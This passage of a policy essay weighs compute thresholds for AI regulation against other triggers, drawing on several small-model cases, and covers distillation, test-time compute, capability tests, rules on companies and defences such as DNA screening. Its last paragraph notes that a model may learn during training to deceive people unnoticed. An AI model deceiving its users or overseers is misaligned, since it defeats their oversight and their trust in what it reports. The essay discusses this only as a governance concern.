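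A deeper cut to the threshold would reach the small models in the wrong order. If the threshold started at 10^25 FLOP and fell tenfold a year, it would reach VibeThinker-3B after about 17 months, Little Dragon after 18 and the biology model after two years. By then it would be below 10^23 FLOP, which hundreds of models had already passed by the end of 2024. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

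Barnett could fairly reply that this is the wrong test, because the threshold falls to keep up with general models that become dangerous with less computing power. A falling threshold makes sense for that purpose, but it doesn't help with narrow skills.

A separate threshold for biology models could catch the model in the table if it were set low enough. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from an AI developer, notes that biology models have typically used less compute than language models, and favours separate thresholds for different kinds of model. The 2023 US order set its biology threshold at 10^23 FLOP, just too high to catch the model in the table. A threshold of 10^22 would catch it but would still miss many smaller biology tools. Cohere also warns that developers could avoid the lower threshold by reducing the share of biological data. A rule could avoid that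 problem if it applied to any model whose training data include viruses that infect people, which a developer knows before training starts.

### Counting the teacher

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways to account for a teacher model. The first would give a student model the same duties as any teacher above the threshold, however little compute the student's own training used. The second would lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, because distillation can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten.

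Some proposed changes are meant to stop developers from using distillation to stay under a threshold. A developer could reuse a model already below the threshold to get the abilities of a larger one. It could also train a huge model, never release it, and sell a distilled version, though whether this works depends on how well regulators check for unreleased models. Small versions of flagship models can be strong. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) say in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, yet could beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics. A few months later, o3-mini matched o1 at both.

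However, giving student models their teacher's duties would work badly in the four cases. It would very probably cover Little Dragon because Kimi K3 wrote the explanations in its training data, although the skill came from a compiler's search. It would miss the biology model, which had no teacher. Outsiders can't tell whether it would cover VibeThinker-3B, because Xu and colleagues don't name its teachers. Cutting the EU's threshold tenfold for distilled models would put it at 10^24 FLOP, too high to cover any of these three models.

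Pistillo and Villalobos expected little extra work for regulators, since so few organisations trained models of this size. But a rule that passes the teacher's duties on to the student would cover students of any size. They acknowledge in a footnote that distillation is cheap enough for the number of developers to grow a great deal, citing Orca, an early distilled model built by a team of six. A rule limited to companies that distil their own large models, which is close to the clause New York deleted, would still deal with unreleased teachers, with a much smaller burden.

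They also propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. The figure comes from a scaling law in which loss falls in proportion to C^−0.15, where C is training compute. Measured losses vary by about 1 per cent, so Pistillo and Villalobos look for an improvement of 2 per cent to be confident that it is real:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

An improvement of that size therefore takes 14.4 per cent more compute, which they round up. This threshold is stricter than the European Commission's one-third rule, but it would catch neither model here. Post-training VibeThinker-1.5B took at most about 8 per cent of its base model's compute, and Little Dragon's share was probably well under 1 per cent. A small change in general loss is a poor measure of what a model has learned about one task.

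### Counting the computing behind each answer

A threshold on training compute also misses what a model gains from longer reasoning or repeated attempts. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a 4-billion-parameter Alibaba model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini by combining many attempts in a new way.

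Pistillo and Villalobos would count this extra computing as an equivalent amount of training compute. They estimate that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP per request. Using a thousand times as much per request gives roughly the same gain as a hundredfold increase in training compute, so the law would treat the model as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP. Gains usually level off after that, except in mathematics and programming, where using 100,000 to a million times as much computing per request can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

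Test-time compute is difficult to count because it depends on the user. If the rate for mathematics also holds for smaller increases, VibeThinker-3B's 32 attempts at a problem would raise its total to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, still under the EU's threshold. About 150 attempts would put the model over the threshold. Sina Weibo published the weights, so it cannot know how many attempts anyone makes.

Governments could instead monitor how people use models on rented chips. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict use, and finds that fifteen can build on technology that large providers already run. None is adequate against a capable state that controls its own servers. The ratings don't cover people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

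Goemans and colleagues suggest that cloud companies combine several signals, such as who the customer is, whether an automated check finds dangerous content, and whether computing use jumps. They acknowledge that privacy law, technical limits and cost might rule this out. Misuse that needs little computing might not produce a jump. For example, Fort's scans for software flaws needed less than 4 × 10^18 FLOP, about 20 minutes' work for eight H100s.

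### Capability tests need a shortlist

Critics of compute thresholds would rather measure what models can do. Cohere compares judging an AI model by its compute to judging electrical danger by wattage, even though the same wattage could power a refrigerator or run through a dangling live wire. Epoch AI, writing with Google DeepMind's policy team, gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which scored 77 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, against 48 per cent for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 was GPT-4o with extra reasoning training, which probably added less than a tenth to the compute. If so, a regulator who compared only the compute would have expected the two models to perform about equally well.

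Cohere suggests applying the rules to models that score in the upper percentiles on regularly updated tests of capability, safety or risk. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation keep updating a definition of a frontier model based on the capabilities relevant to the risks in question. Unlike any general compute threshold, a good test of dangerous skills would flag the biology model without also flagging VibeThinker-3B and Little Dragon.

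Unlike a fixed test, Cohere's percentiles would cover a model only while few others are as good. If a hundred models could give the same dangerous help, a rule for the top 5 per cent would miss most of them, although each would be as harmful as the first.

The larger problem is choosing which models to test. Pistillo and Villalobos report that Hugging Face listed more than a million models at the end of 2024, over 80,000 of them modified versions of Llama. Officials can't give each one a serious biology test. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that relying on developers to report dangerous results would give them a good reason not to look for any. So officials need an easily checked criterion for a shortlist, such as training compute, the number of users or the subject of the training data. They can then use a capability test to decide what happens to the models on the list.

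A model also can't be tested until it exists, but some duties, such as protecting it from theft, matter during training. Compute still has an advantage here because developers decide roughly how much to use before training begins. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also describes compute as fairly easy to verify. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators could see which companies were scaling up by tracking their chips and energy use.

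A company's budget and whether its data include human viruses are both known before training, so defenders slightly overstate the case when they conclude that no substitute for compute can be checked in advance. These checks can identify a company or a subject, but not which of several general models is likely to be the most capable. Compute still has no good replacement for that purpose, even if Epoch AI is right that it is becoming a less reliable guide.

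Capability tests can also miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject such tests as the main trigger for this reason, and use them only to adjust the compute threshold. Goemans and colleagues add that tests before release can underestimate what users later achieve with better tools or restricted data. They want developers to estimate what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, and to test again when new techniques appear.

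### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the few companies at the frontier instead of trying to identify dangerous models. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that the United States has between five and ten frontier developers.

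If the rules applied to companies that spend above a set amount, a regulator would not have to decide whether failed training runs count towards a computing threshold, or what to do with a model that keeps learning after release. The rules would cover o1-mini along with o1. They would also cover dangers that don't come from any one model, such as a careless company letting a rival state steal a powerful training method, or hundreds of small models working together. Lawmakers would have to update the figure less often, because spending by the leading companies changes more slowly than their training methods do.

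Spending is a better measure for this purpose than revenue, which California and New York use to decide who has the larger duties. A start-up can spend billions before it earns anything.

A $1 billion spending limit leaves out small developers altogether. Post-training VibeThinker-1.5B cost under $8,000, so a company could post-train 125,000 such models before its spending reached $1 billion. Lowering the limit would not solve this, because it would burden ordinary start-ups long before it covered a university laboratory or a criminal group. Goemans and colleagues find that rules on organisations work poorly for open-weight models, which many different parties handle.

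Little Dragon illustrates the reverse problem. The paper by Tang and colleagues shows that most of its developers work at Amazon, which surely spends enough to be covered. The same model would not be covered if it came from the University of California, San Diego, where the other two developers work. This difference matters little, because the duties would concern how Amazon manages its AI work as a whole, and a harmless kernel model would add almost nothing to them.

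The biology model is a more serious omission. The university spends too little, but even a drug company that spent $2 billion on biology models might escape, because the sample law counts only work on models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this limit. Their proposal is for frontier risks, and they leave narrow systems to other laws. On those terms it is probably the best of the alternatives to a compute threshold, though it answers a different question from the one that small models raise. (Ball now works at OpenAI, which the rule would cover.)

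A related idea is a self-regulatory organisation, a body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering one. Members could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules would stifle companies. It would still need a threshold on compute, spending or something similar to decide who counts as a frontier developer.

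### Controlling weights and research

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, later rules can do little about them. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. If only a few people had them, the authorities might stop them from spreading, but could hardly prove that no other copy existed.

A government could require a safety check before developers release any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. This would not directly cover VibeThinker-3B, Little Dragon or the biology model, but it could hold back a teacher model like Kimi K3 and slow down the small developers who would have used it to train their own. It would also burden everyone who builds on open models, nearly all of whom are harmless. The main objection is that developers in other countries would keep publishing. A delay can still be worthwhile if defenders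 use the time, but a check in one country wouldn't guarantee a delay.

Barnett goes further and expects that governments would have to restrict some research to hold back AI for more than a few months. The limits would ideally apply only to work that improves general AI abilities. Officials might track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work.

The scope would be hard to settle. VibeThinker-3B's training recipe works for several subjects, so a regulator might count it as general progress. Faster kernels, like those Little Dragon writes, let a small, unmonitored cluster perform more FLOP in a month, though they don't reduce the FLOP a capability takes. Research on specialised biology models could continue, although it may be the more dangerous kind.

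Enforcement would be harder still. Researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and states could run secret programmes. Barnett replies that others might notice if a government recruited the few people who can advance the frontier. But about half of the pre-training improvements in Barnett's earlier study needed no more than eight H100s, which makes the work itself easy to hide.

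For now, Barnett asks governments only to preserve the option of stricter rules:

- Find existing stocks of AI chips, and require new chips to report their location at all times in order to work.
- Sell fewer chips directly to small buyers and offer them cloud access instead.
- Keep chip manufacturing in few hands.
- Pay for research into monitoring that can tell training from ordinary use.
- Make developers report capabilities and incidents, protect whistleblowers, and perhaps place permanent inspectors in AI companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.
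- Begin exchanging information with China.

Most of these measures would help with the large model on H100s, since they concern big clusters and the companies that own them. But developers may learn to spread training across many sites, which would make monitoring large clusters less reliable. Only the measure on cloud access might help with small developers, because their training would then take place in somebody else's data centre. The data centre's owner would see little unless it also inspected what its customers were doing, which would raise the privacy problem again.

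These steps cost far less than a halt. A government that never intends to stop AI development has less reason to pay for them, though Barnett points out that slowing or steering development would require much the same equipment.

### Defences that don't depend on the model

The remaining approach is to make attacks harder whatever model the attacker uses. Goemans and colleagues give the example of screening DNA orders. The US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders thoroughly. Screening can stop a dangerous order whether the design came from the invented biology model, a frontier model or a textbook. On the same principle, banks can question unusual payments and software companies can repair flaws faster. None of these measures would require regulators to examine VibeThinker-3B or Little Dragon.

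This approach makes DNA suppliers, banks and software companies pay instead of AI developers, so AI developers may be tempted to support it. Some of the measures are worth paying for even if AI adds little to the danger, because criminals and careless laboratories already posed a risk before language models existed.

Rules on how ordinary businesses use AI can become very broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required impact assessments for any AI system with a material effect on access to things like jobs, credit or housing. A business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write one, because an algorithm determined who saw the advertisement. Measures aimed at a specific crime or a dangerous product avoid most of this problem. Many harmful uses of AI, such as identity fraud, are already illegal.

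A stronger objection is that each defence works against only one kind of attack, which someone has to anticipate. DNA screening also has gaps, since the rule for federally funded researchers doesn't bind private buyers, and new protein designs are harder to recognise. Goemans and colleagues offer such measures only as a complement to rules on companies, AI systems and cloud services, because those rules may fall short or take a long time to mature.

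They also do little about dangers that arise inside an AI developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model may learn during training to deceive people, and that its users would be unlikely to notice. Banks and DNA suppliers can't help with that, so the large model on H100s would still need its own rule.
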